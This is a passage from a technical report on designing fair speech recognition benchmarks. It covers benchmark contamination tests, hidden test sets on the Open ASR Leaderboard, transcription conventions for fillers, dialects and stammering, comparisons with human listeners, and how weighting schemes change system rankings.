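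### Silenced numbers and matching spellings

For the second test, Lebryk and colleagues silenced a number everywhere it occurred in a clip. A model that depends on the audio should rarely output the exact number. On LibriSpeech, however, the models with the highest rates restored about 40% of the missing numbers. In one VoxPopuli clip about the 2011 draft budget, one model supplied the year even though the recording no longer contained it.

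Models can easily guess some numbers from the rest of the sentence, so the researchers looked separately at numbers that models could not easily predict without audio. Cohere's rate on VoxPopuli rose from 27% to 36% on these numbers, so guessing from the text is a poor explanation. The researchers also had a synthetic copy of a new parliamentary speaker's voice read the same sentences. Only Cohere and Canary restored clearly more numbers from the original VoxPopuli recordings than from the new voice. This test is good evidence about only two of the 11 models, and only on VoxPopuli.

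The third test uses pairs of spellings that sound the same. VoxPopuli transcripts always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech transcripts use "Mister". LibriSpeech also contains both "anyone" and the older "any one". For each pair, Lebryk and colleagues calculated how often a model matched each spelling when the reference used it, and took the lower of the two rates. A model that always outputs "anyone" scores 0%, and one that outputs either spelling at random scores at most about 50%. Six models scored significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight scored above 50% on "anyone" and "any one".

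This problem is milder because both spellings are correct. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), Hume AI's speech benchmark, uses an earlier version of these tests and also treats spelling as less serious than reproducing missing or contradicted words. A model might also choose "any one" because the sentence sounds old-fashioned, which is a reasonable use of context.

The study does not establish how the models acquired this behaviour. Lebryk and colleagues mention leaked test data, memorisation and selecting models by their benchmark scores as possible causes. Public information suggests that most of the models with high copying rates were trained on less than a million hours of speech, while Qwen3 was trained on 40 million, but the models differ in many other ways. Hume AI has an interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, because its own benchmark uses data that developers can't see. It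 has published the code, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

### Separate speakers and fresh recordings

One basic defence is to ensure that nobody in the test data also appears in the training data. Otherwise a model may do well partly because it has learned the test speakers' voices, which will not help it with new users. In Hugging Face's copy of VoxPopuli, 40% of the test speakers also appear in the training data.

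That overlap does not explain the copying, however. The six leading models reproduced 22% of the reference errors for speakers who also appeared in the training part and 26% for the others. Even when speakers are separated, recordings in one corpus still have other things in common, such as the room, the microphones and the transcribers' habits. Lebryk and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a corpus by date, speaker or other recorded attributes rather than at random.

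Recordings made after a model's training data was collected offer stronger protection. For a new counterpart to LibriSpeech, Lebryk and colleagues chose 14 LibriVox readers who had published nothing before the models' training ended. New readers are safer than new recordings by established readers, whose voices may already be in the training data. A recent upload date does not guarantee a recent recording, since a video uploaded this year may contain an interview from 2015.

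Once builders publish recordings, later models can train on them, so the benchmark regularly needs new ones. Each new set may be easier or harder than the last, so builders should also test several older models on it. If every model's WER rises by about two points, the new recordings are probably harder, but if one model's WER rises by eight points, that model may have overfitted to the old recordings.

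### Hidden test sets

Builders can also keep the recordings secret and run the models themselves. In May, Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) announced 11 hidden sets from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI. The sets contain about 30 hours of read and conversational English in American, British, Indian, Canadian and Australian accents. In November, *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents from a third supplier, Liva AI.

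Developers submit a model with its results on the public sets. The maintainers check these results, then run the model on the hidden recordings. They publish averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents, but no score for any single set, because a developer could use such scores to target one supplier or accent.

This secrecy makes the results less useful for comparing groups of speakers. When the sets were introduced, the average for "non-US" accents combined Indian with British, Canadian and Australian English, so a serious problem with one could go unnoticed. The American sets were also more often conversational (three of five, compared with two of the six others). Since conversation is usually harder, this could make the gap between American and other accents look smaller than it is.

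Outsiders also can't check the recordings, the transcripts or the speakers' labels. Researchers discovered the errors in VoxPopuli because anyone could listen to it, and the same errors in a hidden set might go unnoticed for years. Hugging Face acknowledges that secret data may seem to conflict with openness, but argues that it makes the leaderboard more trustworthy because developers can't exploit it as easily. The maintainers also say they took extra care with the quality of the audio and transcripts, and built tools to find mismatches between them. These precautions are reassuring, but they don't replace an outside check. An independent auditor could examine a random sample under a confidentiality agreement, and the maintainers could publish old sets when they replace them.

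Another objection is that both data companies also sell training data to developers of speech recognition systems, as Wei Chu, a researcher at the company Olewave, pointed out in a comment on the announcement. A customer could have an advantage even without receiving the test recordings, because the supplier's other data may use similar speakers, equipment and transcription rules.

The maintainers agreed that caution was necessary and had asked both companies not to give the test data to clients. Appen (2026) describes its recordings as off-limits to model developers. The maintainers also argue that using several suppliers limits the advantage from any one of them, and they leave the hidden sets out of the leaderboard's default average. Chu added that good open datasets get less attention because their creators have no sales teams, and the maintainers replied that anyone can propose a dataset.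 The precautions are sensible, but outsiders still have to trust the suppliers to keep their promise.

Hidden sets work best with models that the maintainers can download. To test a commercial service that runs only on its owner's computers, the maintainers would have to send the owner the recordings, which the owner might be able to keep.

### Whether hidden benchmarks last longer

Even a secret benchmark can stop being useful if the best models all get nearly the same score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied this problem, called saturation, in 60 benchmarks for language models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error to get R, and defined a saturation index as

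S = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 when they are clearly different. Akhtar and colleagues called a benchmark highly saturated if its index was at least 0.7, which means the two scores differ by less than about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones.

This is weak evidence about hidden speech sets. All 60 benchmarks consisted of text, and only four were private, so the study could have missed even a large difference. Saturation is also an unreliable sign of contamination. Models may reach similar scores on a hidden test because they have all become good at the task, and scores on a contaminated public test may still differ widely if only some models trained on it.

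The finding gives builders a reason not to rely on secrecy alone. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger test sets tended to be less saturated. They recommend updating benchmarks regularly, rotating the hidden parts and setting rules for when to retire a benchmark.

Benchmark designers could combine these defences by recruiting twice as many speakers as they need and randomly assigning half to a public part and half to a hidden one. Researchers could inspect the public recordings, and each model's results on the two parts would be directly comparable. Suppose two models both have a WER of 9% on the hidden part, but on the public part one has 8.5% and the other 5%. The second model's advantage on the public part probably comes from fitting those recordings. However, if both parts share transcription habits, a model that has learned those habits will gain on both, and the comparison will not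 reveal it.

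## Writing transcripts and scoring rules that treat all groups alike

A transcriber can write "I, um, I want the red one" in full or as "I want the red one". Both transcripts are reasonable, but a system's word error rate (WER) depends on which one the benchmark uses as its reference. If one group hesitates more than another, or uses more words without a fixed spelling, this choice can create a gap in WER between groups that the system recognises equally well. *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025) lists inconsistent human transcription among the possible causes of unequal performance.

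### Fillers, repetitions and stammering

If a reference transcript has 100 words, six of them fillers such as "um", a system that leaves out fillers by design has a WER of 6% even if it transcribes every other word correctly. In the opposite case, where the reference omits the six fillers and the system includes them, the system makes six insertions on 94 words, a WER of 6.4%.

In the following invented example, the system mishears equally many words from two groups and leaves out all fillers:

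| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the reference | 100 | 100 |
| Fillers among them | 2 | 6 |
| Misheard words | 5 | 5 |
| WER with fillers in the reference | 7% | 11% |
| WER without fillers in the reference | 5.1% | 5.3% |

People speaking a second language may be in Group B's position. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) explains that people hesitate when they struggle to plan what to say, which happens often in a second language. Developers often design systems to leave out hesitations to make the text easier to read.

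Speaking style has a similar effect. *Transcription Policy as a Latent Variable* (Wagner, Zusag and Thallinger, 2026) compared verbatim references with references to the same recordings that contained only the fluent sentence the speaker intended. Scoring one reference against the other gave a WER of 3.7% on TED talks and 12.1% on the AMI meetings. A flawless system that used a different transcription style from the reference would therefore appear to perform much worse on meetings than on talks.

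Real systems mix the two styles. Whisper's WER on the TED talks was 5.7% with one reference and 7.3% with the other, although 3.8% of the intended words were missing from its output in both cases. On AMI, Wagner and colleagues subtracted the share of missing intended words from Whisper's WER and attributed the remainder, about 60% of the WER, to style. The remainder also includes any words that Whisper invented, so the true share may be lower.

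The Open ASR Leaderboard avoids part of the problem. Its text normaliser deletes fillers such as "uh" and "mhm" from both the reference and the output before scoring, as Srivastav and colleagues describe. Repetitions and broken-off words remain. Deleting "mhm" can also remove a complete answer, for example when a doctor asks whether a patient has taken their tablets.

A list of fillers can make scoring differ between regions. *Human vs AI* (Singh, 2026), a thesis on Dutch teenagers' speech, uses a list that includes "zulle" but not "hoor". Flemish speakers add "zulle" to a sentence much as people in the Netherlands add "hoor". Under these rules, a system is penalised for missing "hoor" but not for missing "zulle".

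The choice of reference matters most for people who stammer. Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 systems on 3,430 recordings from interviews with people who stammer, using both kinds of reference. These are the results for four of them:

| System | WER, intended sentence | Rank | WER, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.85% | 1 | 21.95% | 2 |
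| Whisper large-v3 | 16.13% | 2 | 25.01% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.84% | 3 | 28.30% | 6 |
| NVIDIA CTC | 27.43% | 5 | 17.20% | 1 |

Someone dictating an article would prefer Canary because it removes more of the repetitions, while a speech therapist who wants to know which sounds cause trouble would prefer the CTC system. Toyin and colleagues suggest that the systems differ because Canary and Whisper predict each word partly from the words they have already written, while CTC systems rely more on the sound at each moment. However, another of NVIDIA's CTC systems did not fit the pattern and had almost the same WER on both references (25.6% and 25.5%).

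Benchmark builders can provide both verbatim and cleaned transcripts by transcribing everything and marking the fillers, repetitions and broken-off words. A program can then delete the marked words to produce the intended sentence. If the builders keep only a cleaned transcript, someone has to listen to the recording again to recover the verbatim version.

### Words with more than one spelling

The leaderboard's normaliser closely follows Whisper's, which converts British spellings to American ones in both the reference transcript and the system's output. That is fair to British speakers, but the spelling list covers only two well-documented standards and does not change the Scots "cannae" to "cannot". If the reference contains "cannae" and a system writes "cannot", it is scored as an error. That is right for a dialect archive but too strict for subtitles, so benchmark builders should decide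 how to treat such words before they see any scores.

This problem can occur even in a standard language. In Dutch, "mijn" ("my") is often shortened in speech to "m'n" or "me", and "het" ("it" or "the") to "'t". When Singh tested Google's recogniser for phone calls on 40 sentences from teenagers, treating such forms as equal lowered its WER from 12.8% to 7.0%, so almost half of the measured errors were differences in how contractions were written.

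For dialects without a standard spelling, transcribers often write words roughly as they sound, so the character error rate can't fully show whether a system understood the speaker, as Tu and colleagues acknowledge. Their references for Min are written in Mandarin, which avoids the spelling problem but favours systems that translate.

*Vimarsha*, the benchmark of 22 Indian languages, instead accepts several spellings of a word. Bhogale and colleagues built the list of accepted forms in three steps:

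1. Several recognisers transcribed each recording, and a program aligned their outputs and grouped the places where they differed.
2. An annotator removed wrong forms and added valid ones that were missing, searching the web for evidence of use where necessary.
3. A second annotator checked the result.

The scoring program then compares a system's output with the closest combination of accepted forms. In English, a reference such as "the colour/color is okay/OK" would allow four versions. The 133 annotators accepted an average of 1.5 forms per word, from 1.3 in Bodo and Nepali to 1.9 in Kannada, Kashmiri and Maithili. If only one spelling were accepted, error rates would probably rise more in the last three languages, and a comparison between languages would partly measure how much their spelling varies.

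Bhogale and colleagues do not report how their systems would have scored with a single spelling. They cite an earlier version of the method that lowered WER by 6.3 points across the same number of languages. That version used a language model to propose alternative spellings, which Bhogale and colleagues avoided because the model might produce spellings that nobody uses. Because the methods differ, 6.3 points is only a rough guide to the effect in *Vimarsha*.

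Their own method has a different weakness. The recognisers supply most of the candidate spellings, so the annotators may overlook a valid one that only a later system produces. Builders can reduce this risk by reviewing each new system's most frequent mismatches, adding any valid forms and rescoring all the systems.

### A procedure for transcription

Transcribing speech by hand often takes four to ten times as long as the recording, according to research that Harrington and colleagues cite. Transcribing the invented national benchmark's 173 hours of speech would therefore take about 700 to 1,700 hours.

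Automatic shortcuts in transcription can change whose speech a benchmark contains. Lathouwers and colleagues looked for reliable transcripts of Dutch children's reading by comparing a recogniser's output with the text the child was supposed to read. If the two match, the transcript is probably correct. But recognisers tend to do better on fluent speech, so a benchmark that kept only the matches would leave out many children who stumble.

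A procedure that treats the groups alike could have five steps:

1. Write guidelines for fillers, repetitions, numbers, contractions, dialect words and unclear speech, with examples from every group.
2. Hire transcribers who know the variety they will transcribe.
3. Have two people independently transcribe a sample from every group.
4. Calculate how often they disagree in each group, and have a third person settle the differences.
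5. Apply one text normaliser to all recordings, after testing it on every group.

In the national benchmark, retranscribing two of the 20 speakers in each cell would cover 104 people and about 17 hours of speech. Each region would have 26 of these speakers, enough to notice a large difference between regions in how closely the two transcripts agree.

The two transcribers must not see each other's work. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016) describes a commercial process in which one person transcribes from scratch and a second listens and corrects the text. The second pass improves the transcript but doesn't measure agreement, because the second person may accept a plausible mistake. A machine-made draft creates the same risk and could also favour the system that produced it.

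Reporting agreement only for the whole benchmark can hide a serious problem. The annotation company for *GigaSpeechBench* reported a transcription accuracy above 98%. If the 60 hours of Chinese dialects were only 90% accurate and the other 630 hours were 99% accurate, the average would still be 98.2%. (The dialect figure is invented, since Tu and colleagues give no accuracy for individual groups.)

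Suppose two transcribers disagree on 2% of the words from one region and 8% of the words from another. A five-point gap in a system's WER between these regions could then come largely from the reference transcripts. If the transcribers heard the same word but spelled it differently, the guidelines need another rule. If they heard different words, a listener from the area may be able to settle it. Builders can leave the remaining unclear words out of the score, but should report how many they left out for each group.

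Builders can test the normaliser on pairs of short transcripts collected from each group. Some pairs should count as equal, such as "twenty percent" and "20 percent", and others should not, such as "I can go" and "I can't go". Toyin and colleagues used a normaliser that did not convert numbers, so when Whisper wrote "20 percent environmental" instead of "twenty percent environmental", one of the three words counted as an error.

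Rules that merge too many words can also hide real errors. Changing every Dutch "me" to "mijn" ("my") removes a spelling difference, but "me" can also mean "me" as in English, so confusing the two words would no longer count as an error. Builders should also compare how much normalisation lowers the WER in each group. A much larger drop in one region may mean that its transcribers followed different conventions, while a very small drop in a dialect may mean that the rules don't cover it.

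### Human listeners as a yardstick

A high error rate can mean that the system is poor or that the recordings are hard for anyone. Having people transcribe the same recordings helps to show which. In the 2016 study, professional transcribers' error rate was almost twice as high on CallHome, a set of informal phone calls, as on Switchboard. A system that also does worse on CallHome is doing worse on recordings that people find harder too.

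*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) compares human listeners with speech recognition systems on the speech of Dutch children, older adults and Flemish speakers. In the preliminary results from July, the systems did about as well as native Dutch listeners, and better in some cases. Google's telephone recogniser was the most accurate system. Small differences between people and systems were related to the speaker's age, regional accent and length of utterance.

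Huisman's thesis *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech* (January 2026) describes an experiment of this kind in detail. Twenty adults, half of them parents or carers, listened to 40 sentences from children aged 7 to 11 who were talking to a machine. The adults all used the same laptop and headphones and heard each sentence once. Singh ran a similar experiment with ten male listeners in their early twenties, six of whom regularly talked to teenagers. The table gives the WERs from both theses.

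| Speakers | Listeners used to the age group | Other listeners | Google's system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 18.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| Teenagers | 16.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| Teenagers, contractions treated as equal | 11.6% | 14.2% | 7.0% |

On children's speech, another system had a WER of 18.5%, compared with 17.6% for all listeners together. Neither system differed significantly from the listeners. The listeners left out more words than the systems did, perhaps because they wrote nothing when they were unsure.

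Singh's groups of six and four men are too small to establish the conclusion that talking to teenagers helps people understand them. Treating contractions and their full forms as equal also shrinks the gap between the two groups from 4.8 to 2.6 points, so scoring rules affect comparisons between people as well as between systems.

They may also have raised the listeners' error rates on children's speech. One of the five sentences with the highest WER was "me vader me broer en me moeder" ("my father, my brother and my mother"). Huisman had asked the listeners to write contractions as they heard them. Anyone who understood the child but wrote the standard "mijn" each time made three errors in seven words, a WER of 43%. The listeners' average WER on this sentence was 36.4%.

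The number of times people may listen also affects their error rate. In a trial before the main experiment, one person had a WER of 20.4% after hearing each clip once and 13.7% when allowed to play it up to three times. The person had already heard the clips in the first round, so the effect of replaying alone may be smaller. Huisman chose a single hearing because people can't replay a conversation. *Too Good to Be True* (2026), a study of noisy English recordings, let its 20 listeners pause and replay, which is closer to how a transcriber works. It also put people's and systems' transcripts through the same normaliser.

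Listeners from outside a region are a poor standard for judging how well systems recognise its speech. Popa, in *How good are humans at recognizing Flemish speech*, used ten sentences from each of four Flemish regions and found that recognisers made fewer errors than Dutch listeners. Flemish listeners might have made fewer errors than both. Weng's *Human vs AI*, a student poster on Dutch speakers over 65, reports that listeners' error rates differed significantly by the speaker's region and age, while the systems' did not. Speakers who were hard for people to understand also tended to be hard for systems, which suggests that unclear speech or poor audio explains some of the errors.

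A few dozen sentences can also misrepresent a group. Huisman removed clips with disruptive background noise or nonexistent words, and the two sentences with the highest WER came from the same nine-year-old. In July, Huisman and colleagues compared the systems' results on the selected sentences with those on the full Dutch test sets and found that the choice of test set affected the conclusions. Builders who want to compare systems with human listeners should therefore choose clips at random from every group and recruit listeners who know each variety.

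### Counting errors by their consequences

Even with perfect transcripts, WER counts trivial and serious errors alike. Some researchers therefore use programs that compare the meaning of two texts, but these can also score transcripts wrongly. Toyin and colleagues tested two of them, BERTScore and SeMaScore, which both give identical sentences a score of 1. When Whisper transcribed "you're a bully" as "your your bullet", BERTScore still gave it 0.84. SeMaScore gave that error 0.37, but gave only 0.63 to "20 percent environmental", which has exactly the right meaning.

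Another approach is to count errors only in important words. Tu and colleagues had a language model mark names and technical terms in the reference transcripts of their recordings on specialist subjects, then calculated an error rate for those words alone. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's ordinary WER was between 5.0% and 9.1% on the twelve English subjects, but its error rate on the marked words was 6.1% in the humanities and 26.8% in AI technology.

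Voice Code Bench goes further and checks whether the transcript preserves a whole value, such as a phone number, file path or email address. The company Besimple built it from 300 recordings of English workplace speech containing 1,482 such values. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, reported in December that two systems with nearly the same WER differed by 8.5 percentage points:

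| System | WER | Values correct | Values lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | about 10% | 87.31% | 188 |
| Parakeet v3 | about 10% | 78.81% | 314 |

A company whose software acts on these values would have good reason to choose Whisper, even though the systems look equally good on WER alone.

A language model judges whether someone could recover each value from the transcript. It accepts a computer command written in symbols or spelled out in words, as long as the meaning is clear. This avoids many of the spelling problems that affect WER, but the judge can also make mistakes. Zhong and Bezzam fixed the version of the judge and published the scoring code, so others can check its decisions.

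They report no results by accent, age or region, and the benchmark is small for comparing such groups. Ten equal groups would have about 148 values each. If a system got 80% of them right, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 9 points between two groups, or more if a few speakers supplied most of the values. A builder who wants to compare groups could give every speaker the same number of values to say, including place names from their region.

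## Combining the results into one score

The invented national benchmark produces an error rate for each of its 52 cells. Buyers and developers usually want one number, so the builders must decide how much each cell counts towards it, and that decision alone can change which system ranks first.

### Four ways to calculate a score

Most benchmarks first group their recordings into domains, each with its own source and speaking style. Suppose there are m domains, and a system makes eᵢ errors on the wᵢ reference words of domain i. Its word error rate (WER) there is rᵢ = eᵢ / wᵢ.

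The pooled average treats the whole benchmark as one long text, so large domains count for more:

Pooled average = (e₁ + … + eₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

The macro-average counts every domain equally, whatever its size:

Macro-average = (r₁ + … + rₘ) / m

The usage-weighted average gives each domain a weight uᵢ, which is its share of the target population. The weights add up to 1:

Usage-weighted average = u₁r₁ + … + uₘrₘ

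The worst-group score is the highest error rate among the speaker groups or domains, and ignores all the others:

Worst-group score = max(r₁, …, rₘ)

Suppose the builders of the national benchmark expand it from 173 hours to about 800 by adding free recordings of audiobooks (440 hours), radio (133 hours) and talks (53 hours). If every style has the same number of words per hour, read speech now supplies 60% of the test words. The table gives each style's share of the test words, the builders' estimate of its share of real use, and the WERs of two systems. All the numbers are invented.

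| Style | Share of test words | Share of real use | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 60% | 10% | 3% | 5% |
| Broadcast | 20% | 15% | 6% | 7% |
| Lecture | 10% | 15% | 8% | 9% |
| Conversation | 5% | 50% | 22% | 17% |
| Sociolinguistic interview | 5% | 10% | 26% | 21% |

System A's pooled average is 0.60 × 3 + 0.20 × 6 + 0.10 × 8 + 0.05 × 22 + 0.05 × 26 = 6.2%. The other scores follow in the same way:

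| Score | System A | System B | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | 6.2% | 7.2% | A |
| Macro-average | 13.0% | 11.8% | B |
| Usage-weighted average | 16.0% | 13.5% | B |
| Worst style | 26% | 21% | B |

System A wins only on the pooled average, and only because of the free recordings. On the original 173 hours, with the same error rates in each style, B would have had the lower pooled error rate, at 12.4% compared with 13.9% for A. A pooled average therefore favors the system that does best on the speech that was cheapest to collect.

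Even with equal weights, the styles on which systems differ most have the most influence on the macro-average. The two systems differ by 1 or 2 points on the three easier styles and by 5 points on the two harder ones, so the harder styles decide which system wins. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five error rates and takes the fifth root, responds to proportional differences. A is ahead on this measure, with 9.6% against B's 10.2%, because B makes two-thirds more errors than A on read speech. The ordinary mean is usually more useful, since someone correcting a transcript cares about the number of wrong words.

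### Where usage shares come from

A company can estimate the share of each speaking style from its own data. A captioning service, for example, can have someone sort a random sample of its customers' audio by style. If the sample has 400 equally long recordings and half are conversation, the estimated share of 50% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The company only needs to keep the counts, not the recordings.

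A new product has no usage records, so its developers can run a trial or ask future customers what they plan to transcribe. For a national benchmark, builders could ask a sample of people to keep a diary of when they talk, to whom and for how long. People are poor judges of how long they talk, so a small group could also carry recorders, as volunteers did for the British National Corpus. Builders should state whether they counted people, hours or requests.

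Some benchmarks serve so many purposes that no single set of weights is right. Their builders can publish the score for every domain and let users enter their own weights. This also helps when usage changes, since anyone can recalculate the averages for old systems without running them again.

### Reweighting a sample that misses the shares

The benchmark does not need to have the same proportions as real use. Each error and each word gets a correction weight:

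Correction weight = share of real use / share of test words

In the 800-hour benchmark, each word of conversation has a weight of 50/5 = 10, and each word of read speech has a weight of 10/60 = 1/6. The pooled average of the weighted words equals the usage-weighted average.

The same correction applies within a style. Suppose a third system has a WER of 30% on children's conversation, 12% on adults' and 18% on older adults'. The national benchmark has the same number of speakers in each age band, so the plain average is 20%. If children produce 15% of all conversation, adults 65% and older adults 20%, the weighted average is 15.9%.

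If builders know the share of each age band and each region but not of every combination, they can use raking. They first adjust the weights to match the age shares, then adjust them again to match the region shares. The second step slightly changes the weighted age shares, so they repeat both steps until the weights match all the shares. Raking assumes that the sample's pattern of ages within regions is roughly right.

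No weight can make up for an empty cell, and large weights make the score less precise because a few recordings then dominate it. If error rates vary equally in every style and each person supplies the same amount of speech, a weighted benchmark is as precise as a correctly proportioned one of this size:

Effective size = actual size / (u₁²/p₁ + … + uₘ²/pₘ)

Here pᵢ is the domain's share of the benchmark. Enlarging the benchmark from 173 to 800 hours raised its effective size from 119 to 144 hours. Adding 20 hours of conversation to the original 173, instead of 627 hours of other speech, would have raised the effective size to 157 hours.

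### Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

Usage shares are estimates, so builders should check whether a plausible error in them would change the order of the systems. The check is unnecessary if one system has a lower error rate than its rival in every domain, because that system wins under any weights. Neither A nor B has a lower error rate in every domain, so comparing them requires the check.

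The weights at which two systems change order are easy to calculate. System A is better by 2 points on read speech and by 1 point each on broadcasts and lectures, while system B is better by 5 points each on conversation and interviews. B wins if conversation and interviews together have more than 28.6% of the weight, and A wins if they have less than 16.7%. Between those values, the result depends on how much of the remaining weight goes to read speech. The estimated share of conversation and interviews is 60%, so A would win only if that estimate were more than 30 percentage points too high.

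To compare many systems, builders can use a computer to draw thousands of sets of weights from the range they consider plausible and count how often each system comes first. If all possible weights are equally likely, B beats A in about 80% of draws. This figure includes absurd cases, such as a population that speaks almost only in lectures, so a narrower range is more informative. Drawing new samples of speakers at the same time would also account for the uncertainty from the recordings.

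Another check is to leave out one domain at a time. With equal weights, B still wins every time, but leaving out either conversation or interviews cuts its lead from 1.2 points to 0.25.

### How the Open ASR Leaderboard averages

The Open ASR Leaderboard ranks systems by a macro-average. The evaluation script from Srivastav and colleagues pools the errors from all recordings in each test set to get one error rate per set, and the leaderboard then takes the unweighted mean of these rates.

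In March 2026, the main English ranking used eight public sets. The table compares their sizes with their weights. It also gives the WERs of Cohere Transcribe, which then led the ranking, and of a later model, from OpenMOSS's *MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B*.

| Test set | Speech | Hours | Share of hours | Weight in the average | Cohere | MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | 58% | 12.5% | 3.08% | 1.63% |
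| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | 23% | 12.5% | 9.34% | 6.78% |
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | 5% | 12.5% | 8.13% | 8.37% |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | 3% | 12.5% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| LibriSpeech other | Audiobooks | 5.1 | 3% | 12.5% | 2.37% | 2.84% |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 10.86% | 7.84% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 5 | 3% | 12.5% | 5.87% | 5.39% |
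| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | 2% | 12.5% | 2.49% | – |

A macro-average is clearly better here than pooling by hours, which would give financial meetings more than half of the weight. But weighting test sets equally does not weight speaking styles equally. LibriSpeech counts twice, so audiobooks have at least a quarter of the weight, and financial meetings and earnings calls have another quarter. AMI, the only set made up entirely of conversation, has an eighth. These weights result from which datasets were available and do not estimate how people use speech recognition.

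The sets included in the average also change. OpenMOSS notes that by July 2026 the leaderboard's runs no longer included TED-LIUM. Cohere averages 5.42% over all eight sets but 5.84% without TED-LIUM, which is one of its easier sets. MOSS averages 4.87% on the remaining seven. Subtracting the published averages would give MOSS a lead of 0.55 points, but its lead on the same seven sets is 0.97 points.

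TED-LIUM was also the only one of the eight sets with a non-commercial licence. Srivastav and colleagues had included non-commercial sets partly to reduce the risk that commercial developers had trained on them, so dropping TED-LIUM removed that safeguard as well as a domain. A leaderboard that changes its sets should number or date each version of the average and recalculate older systems' scores.

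The newest addition to the English results is Voice Code Bench, the set of workplace recordings with file paths, phone numbers and similar values. The leaderboard lists each system's WER and, separately, the share of these values it preserves. Zhong and Bezzam do not say whether the WER on these recordings counts towards the default average.

### The optional hidden sets

The leaderboard's default average leaves out the hidden sets, which protect against contamination, but users can choose to include them. According to Appen, they then appear as two extra columns, one for scripted speech and one for conversation. With eight public sets, each column would count for a tenth of the average.

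Even the modest change of combining the public and hidden sets reordered the top of the table in May. IBM's Granite Speech 4.1 led on the public sets with 5.33%, and Qwen3-ASR-1.7B led on the hidden sets with 8.46%. Zoom's model led on neither but came first, with 6.24%, when users combined the two. Appen writes that Zoom's model rose from fourth place, but Appen's own list of the public top five omits it, and the model's March average of 5.47% would have put it third.

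Appen interprets such shifts as evidence that some models' public scores overstate how well they handle new speech. That is possible, but only 0.21 points separated the top four systems in March, so any new domain could have reordered them. Appen also supplied seven of the hidden sets, so it has an interest in showing that they matter.

The leaderboard has a separate page for the hidden sets, with its own averages. For the overall figure, Hugging Face averages the sets from each data company, then gives the companies equal weight. In May, Appen had seven sets and DataoceanAI had four. If each company's average is a plain mean, American English had 46% of the weight, British 25%, Indian 14%, and Australian and Canadian 7% each. Weighting the companies equally limits any one company's influence but does not reflect how many people speak with each accent.

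If the same rule now applies to Liva AI, the supplier Bezzam announced in November, its Egyptian and Nigerian sets have a third of the weight and Indian English has less than a tenth.

The averages for American and other accents are easier to misread. This was the mix in May:

| | Scripted sets | Conversational sets |
|---|---|---|
| American accents | 2 | 3 |
| Other accents | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a system has a WER of 5% on scripted speech and 15% on conversation in every accent. Its average WER is (2 × 5 + 3 × 15) / 5 = 11.0% on the American sets and (4 × 5 + 2 × 15) / 6 = 8.3% on the others. The system appears to do worse on American accents, although accent has no effect. Its WER would have to be 2.7 points higher on every non-American set for the two averages to be equal.

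The November additions changed this mix, and their effect on the averages depends on whether they are scripted or conversational. In the example, adding one conversational set for each new accent would raise the non-American average to 10.0%, while adding one scripted set for each would lower it to 7.5%. The maintainers could remove the problem by averaging the scripted and conversational sets separately for each accent group, then taking the mean of those two averages, which would give both groups 10.0%. In May, this would not have revealed the score on any single set, because each of the four combinations of style and accent group contained at least two sets.

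The leaderboard has also added Indian English and Hindi sets with public and hidden parts. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes 4,888 speakers from hundreds of Indian districts. The labels include each speaker's region, age, gender, education, occupation and type of phone, so researchers can apply their own weights to groups of speakers as well as to whole datasets.

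### The Danish leaderboard

A leaderboard for Danish uses the same kind of average on five public test sets. Two come from the Danish speech collection CoRal, one of conversational speech and one of read speech. The others are Common Voice, FLEURS and a set of parliamentary speeches. The table gives the WERs (%) of the four best systems in June 2026.

| System | Conversation | CoRal, read | Common Voice, read | FLEURS, read | Parliament | Macro-average |
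|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| syv-transcribe | 20.25 | 9.97 | 7.99 | 9.12 | 8.02 | 11.07 |
| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | 29.22 | 17.07 | 5.52 | 5.24 | 10.89 | 13.59 |
| hviske-v5 | 25.44 | 14.93 | 10.20 | 10.03 | 7.44 | 13.61 |
| hviske-v5.3 | 19.67 | 9.35 | 10.36 | 10.17 | 23.18 | 14.55 |

Scribe v2 and hviske-v5 are only 0.02 points apart when all five sets have equal weight. Scribe v2 makes about half as many errors on FLEURS, while hviske-v5 does better on conversation and parliamentary speech. Three of the five sets are read speech, so it gets 60% of the weight. Averaging those three sets first, and then giving reading, parliament and conversation equal weight, puts hviske-v5 ahead, with an error rate of 14.9% compared with 16.5% for Scribe v2.

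First place depends less on the weights. With those equal weights for the three styles, syv-transcribe still leads, with 12.4%. It would lose to hviske-v5.3 only if parliamentary speeches had less than about 4% of the weight, since hviske-v5.3 is much worse on them. Further down the table, Whisper large-v3 ranks above its faster "turbo" version under any weights, because it has a lower WER on all five sets.

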